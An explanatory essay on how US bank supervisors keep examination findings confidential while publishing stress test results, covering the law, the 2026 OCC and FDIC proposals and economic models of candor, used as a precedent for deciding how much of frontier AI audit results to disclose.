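# Secret bank examinations and published stress tests as precedents for disclosing AI audit results

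## How bank supervisors reach findings and who sees them

Bank supervision is the inspection of individual banks by public officials who can read a bank's internal records, question its staff and make it fix the problems they find. It differs from regulation, the written rules that apply to banks generally. A rule can set a minimum level of capital, and anyone with the accounts can check it. It is much harder to write a rule about whether managers understand the risks in their bank's loans, so supervisors have to assess this directly. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the economic research, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) trace this division of labor to the difference between "hard" information, which is easy to verify, and "soft" information, which takes effort to obtain and judgment to assess.

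US supervisors keep secret most of what they learn from examining banks, but since 2009 they have published stress test results for individual banks. The law and research on both practices are useful to anyone deciding how much to publish from audits of companies that develop advanced AI.

### Capital, runs and deposit insurance

A bank pays for its loans partly with money it owes, mostly deposits, and partly with its owners' money, called capital. Losses reduce capital first. A hypothetical bank, Larkmoor National, has $1 billion in cash and $8 billion in loans. It owes depositors $8.1 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion of capital. If the loans lose a tenth of their value, the owners' capital covers the whole $0.8 billion loss, and depositors lose nothing.

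Depositors can still cause Larkmoor to fail, because they may withdraw at any time and Larkmoor cannot turn its loans into cash at short notice. The first to withdraw get paid in full, so a depositor who merely expects others to withdraw has a reason to go first. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets this out in a small model. A bank with deposits D, cash C and loans L can repay everyone eventually if each dollar of loans turns out to be worth at least (D − C) / L, which for Larkmoor is about 89 cents. If closing the bank destroys a further share ρ of the loans' value, a run can cause it to fail whenever a dollar of loans is worth less than (D − C) / ((1 − ρ)L), or about 99 cents with ρ at 10 percent. Below 89 cents, Larkmoor is insolvent whatever depositors do. Between 89 and 99 cents, it fails only if they run. If its capital were $1.35 billion instead of $0.9 billion, with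 deposits correspondingly lower, the two thresholds would drop to about 83 and 92 cents.

Deposit insurance means most households have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank. It does not cover stocks, bonds or mutual funds, even if the customer bought them at the bank. A company that keeps $5 million at Larkmoor for payroll has $4.75 million uninsured, so it has good reason to take rumors about the bank seriously.

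### A bank's year with its examiners

Suppose that in January a team arrives at Larkmoor from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks. (The Federal Reserve and the FDIC split the state-chartered banks.) The procedure that follows comes from *Bank Supervision* (2024), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reviewed the three agencies' work from 2018 to 2023. Larkmoor's case roughly follows that of a real community bank in GAO's sample, but the dates and ratings are invented.

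The law requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks in good condition. The examiners read internal reports, check transactions, and talk to auditors, risk managers and directors. They find that Larkmoor is lending fast through financial technology partners and poorly understands how much it could lose on those loans. At this point the bank's staff know what the examiners have asked about, but only the examiners know what they think of the answers.

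The team then debates its draft findings with senior officials, specialists and agency lawyers, and may drop a proposed criticism at this stage. At large banks, the OCC requires examiners to record why they dropped a criticism, but that record is internal.

In April the OCC sends Larkmoor its report of examination, which contains several matters requiring attention (MRAs). These are written demands that the bank fix a weakness. Each describes the problem, its cause, the consequences of not fixing it and the correction required, and asks the bank to commit to a date. The report also gives CAMELS ratings, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, plus a composite rating that examiners set by judgment rather than by averaging. Larkmoor gets a composite 2.

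Larkmoor's directors and senior managers read the full report. The FDIC can also see it, as insurer, and so can the Federal Reserve if Larkmoor has a parent holding company. Shareholders, depositors and other banks are not told what it says, because the law treats it as confidential supervisory information that neither the bank nor the officials may freely disclose.

Larkmoor has 30 days to reply with a plan, and OCC examiners check progress every quarter. Repairs can take years. GAO estimated that 72 percent of the 6,775 concerns the OCC issued between January 2018 and May 2023 were closed within two years, and that about 12 percent stayed open for more than four.

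In July examiners return to examine only the financial technology business, and they find two violations of law. The OCC moves to an informal action, which is a confidential agreement or commitment to correct problems. Larkmoor must submit a safety and soundness plan, and the OCC warns that harsher action could follow. Only the same small group of people knows about the violations, the action and the plan.

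The next January, examiners find that the bank has missed its own plan and kept growing. The OCC lowers the composite rating to 3, the level at which its policy makes a formal action likely, and by July it has issued a legally enforceable consent order, which US law generally requires it to publish. Investors, uninsured depositors and journalists only now learn that something is wrong, about fifteen months after the directors did. They can read the order, but they still cannot read the rating or the examination reports behind the order.

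In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners toward material financial risks and limit how far they may look back, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Complaints about a bank's processes and paperwork are therefore less likely to become MRAs at those two agencies than they were in GAO's sample. On December 4 the FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies agree on common examination standards, finished the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The revision keeps the six components and the composite, and ties them more closely to a bank's financial condition. Each agency still has to adopt it.

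### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Supervisors' first argument for secrecy is that it encourages candor. Examiners can demand documents, but they cannot force a risk manager to mention a worry that nobody has written down. If Larkmoor's staff expected their remarks to reach investors and plaintiffs' lawyers, they would presumably say less, and examiners who knew that a harsh sentence could move the share price might soften it. The argument is stronger the more supervision relies on volunteered information rather than on records that the bank must hand over anyway.

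The other defense of secrecy is that publishing ratings could cause runs. If a rating of 4 were published, every uninsured depositor would learn at the same moment that the others also had reason to withdraw their money. In the model above, that could destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.

Runs seem to have brought down solvent banks less often than the theory allows. Correia and colleagues studied 5,120 US bank failures between 1863 and 2024 and report that failing banks were nearly always weak beforehand, whether or not depositors ran. They estimate that 8 percent of failures before deposit insurance involved a run on a solvent bank if closure itself destroyed no value, and 22 percent if it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), by the same economists, uses old newspapers to identify 3,984 runs between 1863 and 1934. Strong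 banks suffered runs too, but they typically survived, in part by giving public signs of their strength. So good news from a credible source can stop a run.

These figures weaken the argument about bank runs but don't refute it. Most of the failures come from a period when no supervisor was publishing ratings on today's scale and withdrawals were slower because depositors had to queue. The share of deposits above the insurance limit has also risen considerably in recent years.

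Market discipline, by contrast, is the pressure that investors, depositors and trading partners put on a bank when they learn that it is taking risks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, made it one of the three "pillars" of its Basel II rules. *Basel II for Physicists* quotes the committee's reasoning that people who understand a bank's activities and controls can reward prudent banks and penalize the rest. In practice, a riskier bank pays more to borrow. But people apply this pressure only if they expect to bear losses. *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (2025) cites earlier US research which found that interest rates on bank bonds tracked each bank's risk less closely when investors thought the government would protect them.

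Market discipline and runs are therefore hard to separate. When the uninsured depositor moves $4.75 million out of Larkmoor, she disciplines the bank if she acts early and a few others follow, but she is part of a run if everyone withdraws at once. People who favor publication for the sake of discipline have to explain why the reaction will stay moderate, and those who oppose it for fear of runs have to explain why investors should keep lending to a weak bank at the interest rate a sound bank would pay.

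Publication would also let outsiders hold the supervisor to account. When findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether an agency missed a problem or saw it and did nothing. GAO found that the Federal Reserve and FDIC had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, yet took no enforcement action before both failed in March 2023. It also found that only 89 of 160 Federal Reserve communications to one large bank went out within the expected time, and heard from examiners at two FDIC-supervised banks who worried that managers had altered conclusions without consulting them. Depositors could not have discovered any of this, but GAO had access to confidential files from 60 institutions and interviewed 109 examiners. A watchdog with such access can do some of what publication would do, though in this case GAO reported after the banks had failed.

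### How a stress test differs from an examination

A stress test is a projection of what would happen to a bank's capital in a hypothetical severe recession. The supervisor writes down a scenario, estimates each bank's losses and income under it, and works out the capital left:

capital after stress = capital today + projected income − projected losses

(Taxes and dividends complicate the sum.) If the result drops below the level that the supervisor demands, the difference is a capital shortfall.

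The US test in June 2026 covered 32 large banks. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the scenario had unemployment peaking at 10 percent, house prices falling 30 percent and commercial property prices falling 39 percent. The banks would have lost about $708 billion. Their combined ratio of common equity tier 1 capital (essentially shareholders' money) to risk-weighted assets started at 12.8 percent, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and fell by 1.6 percentage points. All 32 banks stayed above their minimums.

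Larkmoor's examiners looked at one bank, on its own timetable, and relied heavily on judgment about its people and controls. A stress test applies the same hypothetical recession to all the chosen banks at once, so readers can compare the results. It estimates how much capital each bank would have left after the recession's losses, whereas an ordinary capital ratio measures what the bank has now. The supervisor then publishes each bank's results by name. Hirtle and Kovner point out that the Federal Reserve's 2009 test broke with a tradition of confidentiality by publishing such results.

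The stress test does not replace the examination, because a bank can hold plenty of capital against a recession and still have a management problem or a weakness that the chosen scenario doesn't cover.

### Measuring how markets react

Much of the evidence on whether such announcements matter comes from event studies, which compare a security's price movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. The difference is the abnormal return. If investors learned something new and thought it important, the abnormal return should reflect it.

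Suppose Larkmoor's shares usually move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. On the day the OCC publishes its order, the market rises 1 percent, so Larkmoor's expected return is 1.2 percent. It falls 2 percent instead, an abnormal return of −3.2 percent. The next day the market falls 0.5 percent, so Larkmoor's expected return is −0.6 percent. It falls only 0.1 percent, an abnormal return of +0.5 percent. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.7 percent. To judge whether that could be chance, the researcher compares it with how much Larkmoor's abnormal returns vary on ordinary days. If their daily standard deviation is 1 percentage point, the two-day standard deviation is about 1.4 points. A fall of 2.7 is 1.9 times that, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96.

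A small abnormal return can mislead, because investors may have guessed the news earlier and moved the price before the period the researcher studied. Averages across banks can also hide a reaction. If one bank's shares rise 3 percent on its stress test result and another's fall 3 percent, the average is zero even though both results were news to investors, so some studies average the size of the moves and ignore their direction. When every bank's results come out on the same afternoon, the moves in 32 share prices are not 32 independent observations. Even a large and clear abnormal return shows only that investors learned something, not whether the public was better off as a result.

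### The parallel with AI audits

An auditor of an AI developer is in a position much like a bank examiner's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". That access could include model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The paper proposes that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while auditors and companies can publish a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Someone then has to decide which findings to make public and how soon.

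## Examination reports and ratings that banks may not reveal

Under US law, Larkmoor and its examiners have little choice about who sees the report of examination. Congress exempted these reports from the Freedom of Information Act, each agency restricted by regulation what banks may reveal, and judges developed a privilege that lets the agencies resist subpoenas. How much someone can learn depends on whether they ask the agency, the bank or a court.

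### Asking the agency, the bank and the court

Suppose a journalist asks the OCC for Larkmoor's report. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 8 covers information in or related to examination reports on financial institutions, so the OCC can refuse. Exemption 5, which covers privileged memoranda within and between agencies, gives it another ground for withholding the examiners' internal discussions. Both exemptions allow the agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Neither applies to Larkmoor, which is not a federal agency.

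If a depositor asks Larkmoor instead, the OCC's regulations restrict what the bank can disclose. A bank currently needs the OCC's approval to disclose examination reports, supervisory correspondence and similar material, as the agency explained when it proposed new rules in August (OCC, 2026). The bank can share this material without approval with its own directors, employees, attorneys and auditors, and in some cases with consultants. The rules also suggest that anyone who discloses it without permission could face criminal penalties. Existing FDIC rules are stricter about approval. According to the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank must request approval before nearly every disclosure to an outsider, although the agency routinely grants many types of request.

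The regulations apply to good ratings too, so Larkmoor cannot advertise its composite rating of 2. If banks were free to publish good ratings, many would, and depositors would soon suspect that any bank that kept quiet had a bad one. To keep ratings of 4 secret, supervisors must also stop banks rated 1 or 2 from disclosing theirs.

A shareholder who sues has a better chance of obtaining these records, because a court can order an agency to produce documents. The agency will then usually assert the bank examination privilege. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained the scope of that privilege in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992).

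Shareholders had sued Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company. They alleged that its officers made falsely optimistic statements about bad loans and loss reserves between September 1989 and April 1990, while the New England property market was falling. They wanted the examination reports as evidence of what the officers had known. Fleet refused because the regulations forbade it to release them, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve also refused. A district judge remarked, "Everybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders," and ordered the agencies to produce whatever they had already sent to Fleet.

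The appeals court rejected that reasoning. Examiners have to send the bank their criticisms so that it can respond, and the privilege would be worthless if sending the report forfeited it. The court also accepted the argument that secrecy encourages candor, citing earlier court decisions but no data on how bankers behave.

But the privilege has limits. It covers the agency's opinions and recommendations and leaves out purely factual material, so the court upheld the order to release the factual parts of the examiners' interview notes. A judge can also override the privilege for opinions, after weighing at least five factors:

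- how relevant the evidence is
- whether the same evidence is available elsewhere
- how serious the lawsuit and its issues are
- what part the government plays in the case
- whether officials will become timid once they know that their secrets can come out

The judge may first read the documents privately, and can reduce the harm with redactions or a protective order. The appeals court sent the dispute over the examination reports back to the district court to do this balancing.

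In Larkmoor's report, the number of financial technology loans with late payments is a fact, while the composite rating and the finding that managers poorly understand those loans are opinions. Many passages will mix fact and opinion. The D.C. Circuit noted that some district judges had read examination reports and found parts of them mainly factual.

Larkmoor cannot waive the privilege, because it belongs to the agency. In a 1997 letter, the OCC said it had directed a bank's lawyers not to produce 12 years of examination reports, even for private inspection by a court. But in 1993 the D.C. Circuit ruled that a judge deciding whether documents are privileged may not rely exclusively on the Federal Reserve's own rules about confidential supervisory information (CSI). *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an article in a Yale law journal, points out that secrecy is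 hard to preserve once a private party sues a bank. A shareholder who wins access may still have to read the report under a protective order, which keeps its contents from other investors.

### What a listed bank can tell its investors

Fleet's shareholders based their suit partly on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, under which a company can be liable for misleading investors. A listed bank therefore has to describe its condition honestly without revealing what its examiners think of it. It can mostly do both by publishing the facts of its business but not the examiners' view of them.

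The OCC's August proposal makes this distinction explicit. Information that a bank creates or collects for its own business purposes would not be CSI if it is in the bank's possession, was not prepared by the bank for an agency in response to supervision, and contains no supervisory feedback. A bank could therefore disclose a business plan stored on its own computers, even though the copy it gives to examiners would be CSI. The FDIC's proposal contains a similar exclusion.

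Suppose Larkmoor's shares trade publicly. After the April report, it can publish the size of its financial technology lending, the share of borrowers who are behind on payments, and any increase in its reserve against losses. If the examiners persuaded it that the reserve was too small, investors will see the larger reserve in the accounts but no mention of the examiners. Larkmoor can't publish the MRAs, the rating, or the repair plan it wrote for the OCC. It can discuss the consent order freely once the OCC issues it, but an unsigned draft is confidential.

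Larkmoor's chief executive faces a harder problem when an analyst asks whether the bank's risk controls are sound. Confidently saying yes could become evidence in a suit like the one against Fleet, and saying that the OCC disagrees would break the confidentiality rules. The chief executive can describe the weaknesses without mentioning the examiners, decline to answer, or ask the OCC for permission to say more.

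Investors thus get the numbers, sometimes late, but not the examiners' independent judgment of management, which they would find hardest to produce themselves. The plaintiffs in the Fleet case alleged that the company reported more than twice as much in nonperforming loans and leases for the first quarter of 1990 as for the quarter before. If they were right that officers had known of the trouble since the previous summer, investors waited months for facts that examination secrecy did not stop the company from publishing.

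### The 2026 proposals to loosen the rules

The OCC wrote in August that its current framework for confidential supervisory information (CSI) "generally over prioritizes confidentiality" relative to other interests, including a bank's business needs and the public's ability to hold the agency accountable. In the same document, it warned that uncontrolled disclosure could lead to bank runs and reduce candor. Its main proposed change would let banks share CSI with chosen parties in six situations without asking first. The FDIC, which had not significantly revised its rules for about 30 years, proposed something similar in June.

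| Who could see the material | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Yes, with no special safeguards | Yes, usually without a confidentiality agreement |
| Service providers, including lawyers and auditors | US firms with a contract, a business need and a confidentiality agreement; the bank keeps a log | Outside lawyers, accountants, auditors and qualifying service providers, with a confidentiality agreement |
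| Candidates for senior executive posts | One candidate at a time for each post, with board approval and a confidentiality agreement | People who have received a job offer, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three, during good-faith negotiations, with a confidentiality agreement and other safeguards | Up to three in five years, with a confidentiality agreement; the cap lifts once a written merger agreement exists |
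| A merger partner's advisers | US-based consultants and attorneys | Auditors and legal counsel |
| Nonprofits that compile anonymized data | Yes, under a detailed written agreement | No; the agency asks for comments on the idea |
| Majority shareholders | No; the agency is considering it | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement |

Larkmoor could, for instance, show its financial technology partners the examiners' criticisms of their joint lending, which should make the problems easier to fix. The partners would have to sign an agreement not to share the material or use it for anything else. Both proposals would require such agreements to let the agency sue a recipient who breaks the terms.

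The merger provision has the most safeguards. A possible buyer of Larkmoor could read the examination report, but it would have to promise the OCC that it would do its own investigation, and waive any claim against the OCC over errors in the report. It would also have to agree not to mention CSI in any contract with Larkmoor. The OCC worries that buyers would otherwise make a deal conditional on a particular rating, and that examiners would then feel pressure to adjust their findings to suit it. So even a small, confidential audience can affect what examiners write if it has a financial stake in the findings.

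Allowing banks to share CSI can also lead others to press them for it. The OCC asks whether its safeguards would stop service providers from demanding CSI as a condition of doing business. It raises the same concern about another exception it is considering, which would let banks show CSI to one another. Under the present rules, Larkmoor can tell a partner who presses for its report that disclosure requires the OCC's permission. That excuse would be much weaker if the law allowed Larkmoor to show the report.

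The OCC would also delete the reference in its rules to a federal criminal statute on the misuse of government property. It argues that the reference deters banks from even lawful disclosure, and that recent court decisions cast doubt on when the statute applies. The Justice Department could still prosecute, but the OCC would expect to refer cases to it only in extraordinary circumstances. The FDIC's proposal contains no such change, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

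The comment period for both proposals closed on October 5, 2026. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December, so the older restrictions still apply.

Most of the proposals would allow information to be shared but not published. The company with $4.75 million of uninsured money at Larkmoor would learn nothing from the changes in the table, except possibly the one about nonprofits. The proposals would help banks hire, merge and fix their problems. They would do much less for accountability, the other interest that the OCC says its rules neglect, because people who have signed a confidentiality agreement can't tell the public that an examiner missed something.

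The nonprofit provision is an exception. A university could collect MRAs from 200 banks and publish how often examiners criticize a given practice and how long banks take to correct it, without naming any bank. At present, only a body with GAO's legal access can do that. The scheme's weakness is that banks would choose whether to contribute, and those with a grievance against their examiners might be the most eager. A trade association could also collect the material for advocacy. The FDIC has only asked for views on the idea, including whether readers could identify the bank behind a statistic and what harm inaccurate publications might do.

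### Guarding the files

An agency that keeps its findings secret has to store them, which makes it a target for theft. More than a year before the 2026 proposals, the OCC notified Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks it supervises. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) mentions the breach in its report on the July 16, 2026 joint statement by the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve.

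Under the statement, bank managers tell examiners which of the requested documents they consider highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) lists as examples network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a bank's systems. The agencies will then consider ways to avoid collecting copies, such as reading the documents at the bank, viewing them on the bank's own systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. The FDIC (2026) said the aim is to reduce cybersecurity risk while keeping the agencies' access to the information throughout an examination. The OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) confirms that the approach applies to community banks, so it would cover Larkmoor.

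Penetration test results need secrecy because a thief could use them to break in, which is a separate concern from candor or bank runs. An audit of an AI developer's safeguards is likely to contain similar material, such as working methods for bypassing them, and reading it on site would lower the risk there too. But if examiners keep no copy, there is less for anyone to check later. GAO could report on how the agencies handled Silicon Valley Bank partly because they had kept files.

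The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a confirmed or suspected breach as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. According to the FDIC's press release, the 72 hours begin at discovery. The statement's own wording, as quoted in ABA Banking Journal, is looser. It says the period begins once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a breach occurred and "determines the banks affected". Under that wording, an agency could take three weeks to identify the affected banks and still meet the 72-hour deadline.

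Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that a binding rule gives banks only 36 hours to report a serious breach to their regulators, whereas nobody can enforce the regulators' promise. SIFMA, a financial industry trade group, complains in its framework *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that once data leaves a bank, the bank can see little of who copies or receives it and how they dispose of it. The banks have an obvious interest in handing over less, but the OCC breach gives them a fair argument.

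### When secrecy expires

Under current US rules, age alone does not make an examination report public. The OCC treats a report as CSI even after the bank has closed. It has proposed releasing records at least 25 years old when someone requests them under FOIA, unless an exemption applies and there is also good cause to withhold them, such as personal information. The 1989 and 1990 reports that Fleet's shareholders wanted from the OCC would already be old enough.

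The FDIC's version would instead let the bank itself disclose information that is at least 25 years old, subject to privacy and trade secret law, unless the FDIC objected. A historian could therefore ask the OCC for a report that embarrasses a bank, but might have to persuade the bank to release a similar FDIC report.

The OCC argues that after 25 years most of the people involved will have left, most of the criticisms will no longer apply, and competitors will gain no advantage. Release would then be unlikely to discourage candor, and would let the public and academics judge how the agency supervised banks. These reasons support waiting until a finding is out of date, but they don't support 25 years in particular, and the agency asks whether another period would be better. Findings about an AI model might be out of date within a few years, once the developer has withdrawn it, though a flaw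 that persists in its successors would stay sensitive for longer.

EU law has a much shorter secrecy period, but for a narrower class of information. *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (2018), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from the collapse of Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company that had run a Ponzi scheme. Baumeister, who had lost money in the scheme, asked the German financial supervisor for a special audit report, auditors' reports and its internal documents and correspondence about Phoenix. The supervisor refused, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice how far EU secrecy rules for the supervision of investment firms extend.

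The court ruled that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. Information is confidential if it is not public and disclosing it would probably harm the firm that supplied it, a third party or the working of supervision. The supervisor has to apply this test at the time someone requests the information, so a document that was confidential when the supervisor received it may no longer be. Business secrets that are at least five years old are presumed to be no longer secret, unless the firm shows that they are still essential to its commercial position.

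The presumption doesn't apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as the supervisor's methods and strategy. Nor does the ruling give the public a right to see the rest, since member states may still protect the whole file under national law or open the parts that are not confidential. The five-year presumption removes one common reason for refusal, while the OCC's proposal would also cover the examiners' opinions. Europe therefore doesn't necessarily open its supervisory files 20 years sooner than the OCC proposes to.

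Three months later the court decided a case brought by Enzo Buccioni. Courthouse News reported that he had held an account for eight years at an Italian bank that went into forced liquidation in 2012, and that the deposit protection fund reimbursed only part of his money. He asked the Banca d'Italia for documents about its supervision of the bank, and it refused, citing professional secrecy. According to the court's own summary (European Court of Justice, 2018), authorities may have to disclose even confidential information for use in civil or commercial proceedings, and national authorities and courts must weigh the opposing interests. As with the D.C. Circuit's five factors, access then depends on why a person needs the document, whatever its age, and the person asking has usually already lost the money by that stage.

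## Whether secrecy makes banks more candid with examiners

Economists have worked out conditions under which secrecy would make banks more candid with examiners and others under which it would not. Evidence from real banks is harder to find, partly because only the bank and its supervisor know what information the bank volunteered.

### Why publication could make a bank hide a problem

Prescott (2008) argued in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that publishing examination findings makes them more expensive to collect. The supervisor cannot see everything about a bank's condition and depends partly on what the bank provides. Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explain in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* that a bank that gives bad news to a supervisor who keeps it confidential has only the supervisor to deal with. If the supervisor publishes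 the news, the bank also has to deal with the market's reaction. Only a weak bank will mind this, so the supervisor loses information when it most needs it. It must then accept poorer information or spend more to collect it.

A simple calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose Larkmoor's managers discover a problem in the financial technology loans that examiners have not noticed. Admitting it would cost the bank c, for repairs and closer inspection. If Larkmoor says nothing, examiners find the problem anyway with probability p and impose a penalty F. Publication adds a loss m whenever the problem becomes known, because lenders charge more and some uninsured depositors leave. Larkmoor hides the problem if

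c + m > p(F + m)

Under secrecy, m is zero. Let c be $3 million, F $10 million and, under publication, m $8 million.

| Case | Cost of admitting ($ million) | Expected cost of hiding ($ million) | Larkmoor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, 50% chance of detection | 3 | 5 | Admits |
| Publication, 50% chance of detection | 11 | 9 | Hides |
| Publication, 80% chance of detection | 11 | 14.4 | Admits |
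| Publication, 50% chance of detection, penalty raised to 15 | 11 | 11.5 | Admits |

Publication adds $8 million to the cost of admitting the problem but only $4 million to the expected cost of hiding it, because examiners miss the problem half the time. If examiners were certain to find it, publication would add the same amount to both and leave Larkmoor's choice unchanged. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, Larkmoor hides the problem only when the loss from the market reaction, m, exceeds (pF − c) / (1 − p), which is $4 million.

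The calculation assumes that investors react equally badly to a problem the bank admitted and one it concealed, but they may well punish concealment more. If being caught cost Larkmoor $13 million in the market instead of $8 million, hiding the problem would cost it an expected $11.5 million, and the bank would admit the problem even if examination results were published.

The last row of the table covers a reply by the financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024). They point out that banks in Prescott's model have a reason to deceive supervisors even under secrecy, so the model needs penalties anyway. The model also leaves out any benefit from market discipline. If there is one, they argue, supervisors should raise the penalties for untruthful banks and publish the ratings. That works in theory,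 but a large fine on a weak bank uses up capital that the supervisor wants it to keep. Fining the managers personally would avoid this, though it might make them less willing to hear bad news from their staff.

### How far the power to demand records helps

Another reply to the candor argument is that examiners don't have to rely on a bank's goodwill, because they can demand its records and inspect them. In the calculation, this power raises p, the chance of detection. Larkmoor admits the problem if p is above 30 percent under secrecy, or above 61 percent under publication. So the supervisor need not lose any information by publishing if it can afford enough examiners to raise p above 61 percent.

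That is feasible for late loan payments, which are in the bank's own systems. But if nobody has written a worry down, the chance of detecting it could be close to zero however many examiners there are. Similarly, an auditor can rerun an AI developer's safety test, but may never hear about an engineer's private doubts unless the engineer mentions them. A bank that expects publication also has a reason to write less down, which would make access to its records less useful.

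Keeping examinations secret from the public does little to reduce employees' fear of raising problems within the bank. According to ProMarket's *Fear of Punishment Distorts Bank Financial Reporting* (2022), employees anticipate the consequences of reporting a problem and rarely take one to management unless it is severe. An examiner who talks only to senior managers could therefore get honest answers and still miss problems the managers don't know about.

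Detection also probably gets harder in a downturn, because more banks are in trouble and each takes up more of the examiners' time. Investors who are already nervous also react more strongly to bad news. In the formula, p falls and m rises, and both changes encourage a bank to hide its problems.

### When investors can see what the supervisor does

In Prescott's model, outsiders see neither the findings nor what the supervisor does about them, which is roughly the case with an MRA. In *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Berlin (2015) assumes instead that investors can see the supervisor's intervention even when the findings stay secret. For example, investors will notice if a supervisor makes a bank raise capital or cut its dividend after a stress test.

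In Berlin's model, a bank is either strong or weak, and only the bank knows which. A strong bank's managers always work hard, but a weak bank's managers do so only if the bank has enough capital, because otherwise too much of the reward for success goes to its lenders. Capital is expensive, so a weak bank would rather pass as strong. The supervisor can pay to run its own model, which reveals whether the bank is strong or weak with probability a and otherwise reveals nothing.

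If examination results are secret and the supervisor's model works 80 percent of the time, a weak bank that claims to be strong avoids raising capital 20 percent of the time. Berlin assumes that the supervisor can't fine a bank for lying and can only make it hold the capital it should have held anyway. A weak bank will therefore admit that it is weak only if this lets it avoid raising capital at least as often as lying would. So to get honest reports, the supervisor must excuse weak banks as often as its model fails, here 20 percent of the time, which economists call regulatory forbearance. Because investors know this, they can't be sure that a bank the supervisor leaves alone is strong, so they charge it more to borrow.

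If the supervisor publishes everything, a weak bank gains nothing by admitting it is weak, so every bank claims to be strong and the supervisor has to check all of them. When it can't tell from its model whether a bank is weak, it requires even strong banks to hold capital they don't need. But it no longer knowingly leaves weak banks with too little capital.

Let s be the probability that a bank is strong, V the gain when a weak bank's managers work hard instead of shirking, K the net cost of requiring capital from every bank, and M the cost of running the model on one bank. Publication is better if

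(1 − a) × [(1 − s)V − K] > (1 − s)M

The left side is the harm from forbearance minus the harm from requiring too much capital, both of which arise only when the model fails. The right side is what the supervisor saves under secrecy by not having to check banks that confess. Berlin assumes that the term in square brackets is positive, so a less accurate model makes publication more attractive: the supervisor would have to let too many weak banks off to keep them honest. (The comparison applies only if the model is accurate enough for the supervisor to want confessions at that price. Below some level of accuracy, a secretive supervisor does better to require capital from everyone.)

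This result doesn't justify publishing unreliable findings, because Berlin's inaccurate model often produces no answer but never a wrong one. A real stress test or examination can wrongly classify a sound bank as weak, and publishing that mistake would cause harm that Berlin's analysis doesn't include.

The result also depends on penalties being weak. Berlin notes that if the supervisor could impose very large penalties, secrecy would always be better, because honesty would be very easy to obtain. Mehran and Spatt want larger penalties so that supervisors can publish. They disagree with Berlin mainly because they expect publication to bring other benefits, such as investor pressure on badly run banks. If penalties are heavy enough to keep banks honest whether or not supervisors publish, candor is no longer a reason for secrecy, and the decision depends on those benefits and the risk of runs.

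### Losses that appear after an examination

Secrecy has not made banks fully candid in their accounts. In *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, Gunther and Moore (2002) studied call reports, the financial statements that US banks file every quarter and that investors also use. They compared the original figures in 25,514 year-end reports for 1996 to 1998 with the figures as of May 2000, after any corrections.

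Of the banks that examiners visited in the first quarter after the year-end, 6.3 percent revised their reported capital downward, compared with 2.8 percent of banks that had no examination that year. Among banks that examiners downgraded in that quarter, the share was 18.2 percent.

Examiners might visit troubled banks sooner, and those banks might have corrected their accounts anyway. To isolate the effect of examinations, Gunther and Moore used the legal timetable for them. A bank that is nearly due for an examination is more likely to get one, but the due date alone shouldn't make it revise old figures. They estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the year, the chance that a bank would correct its accounts by increasing its provision for loan losses (the expense it records to cover bad loans). This is a large effect,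 because only 1.3 percent of all the reports had such a correction. It also appeared among banks that already had good ratings of 1 or 2.

The corrections were substantial, averaging more than 0.6 percent of assets when an examined bank raised its provision. For Larkmoor, with $9 billion of assets, that would be about $54 million.

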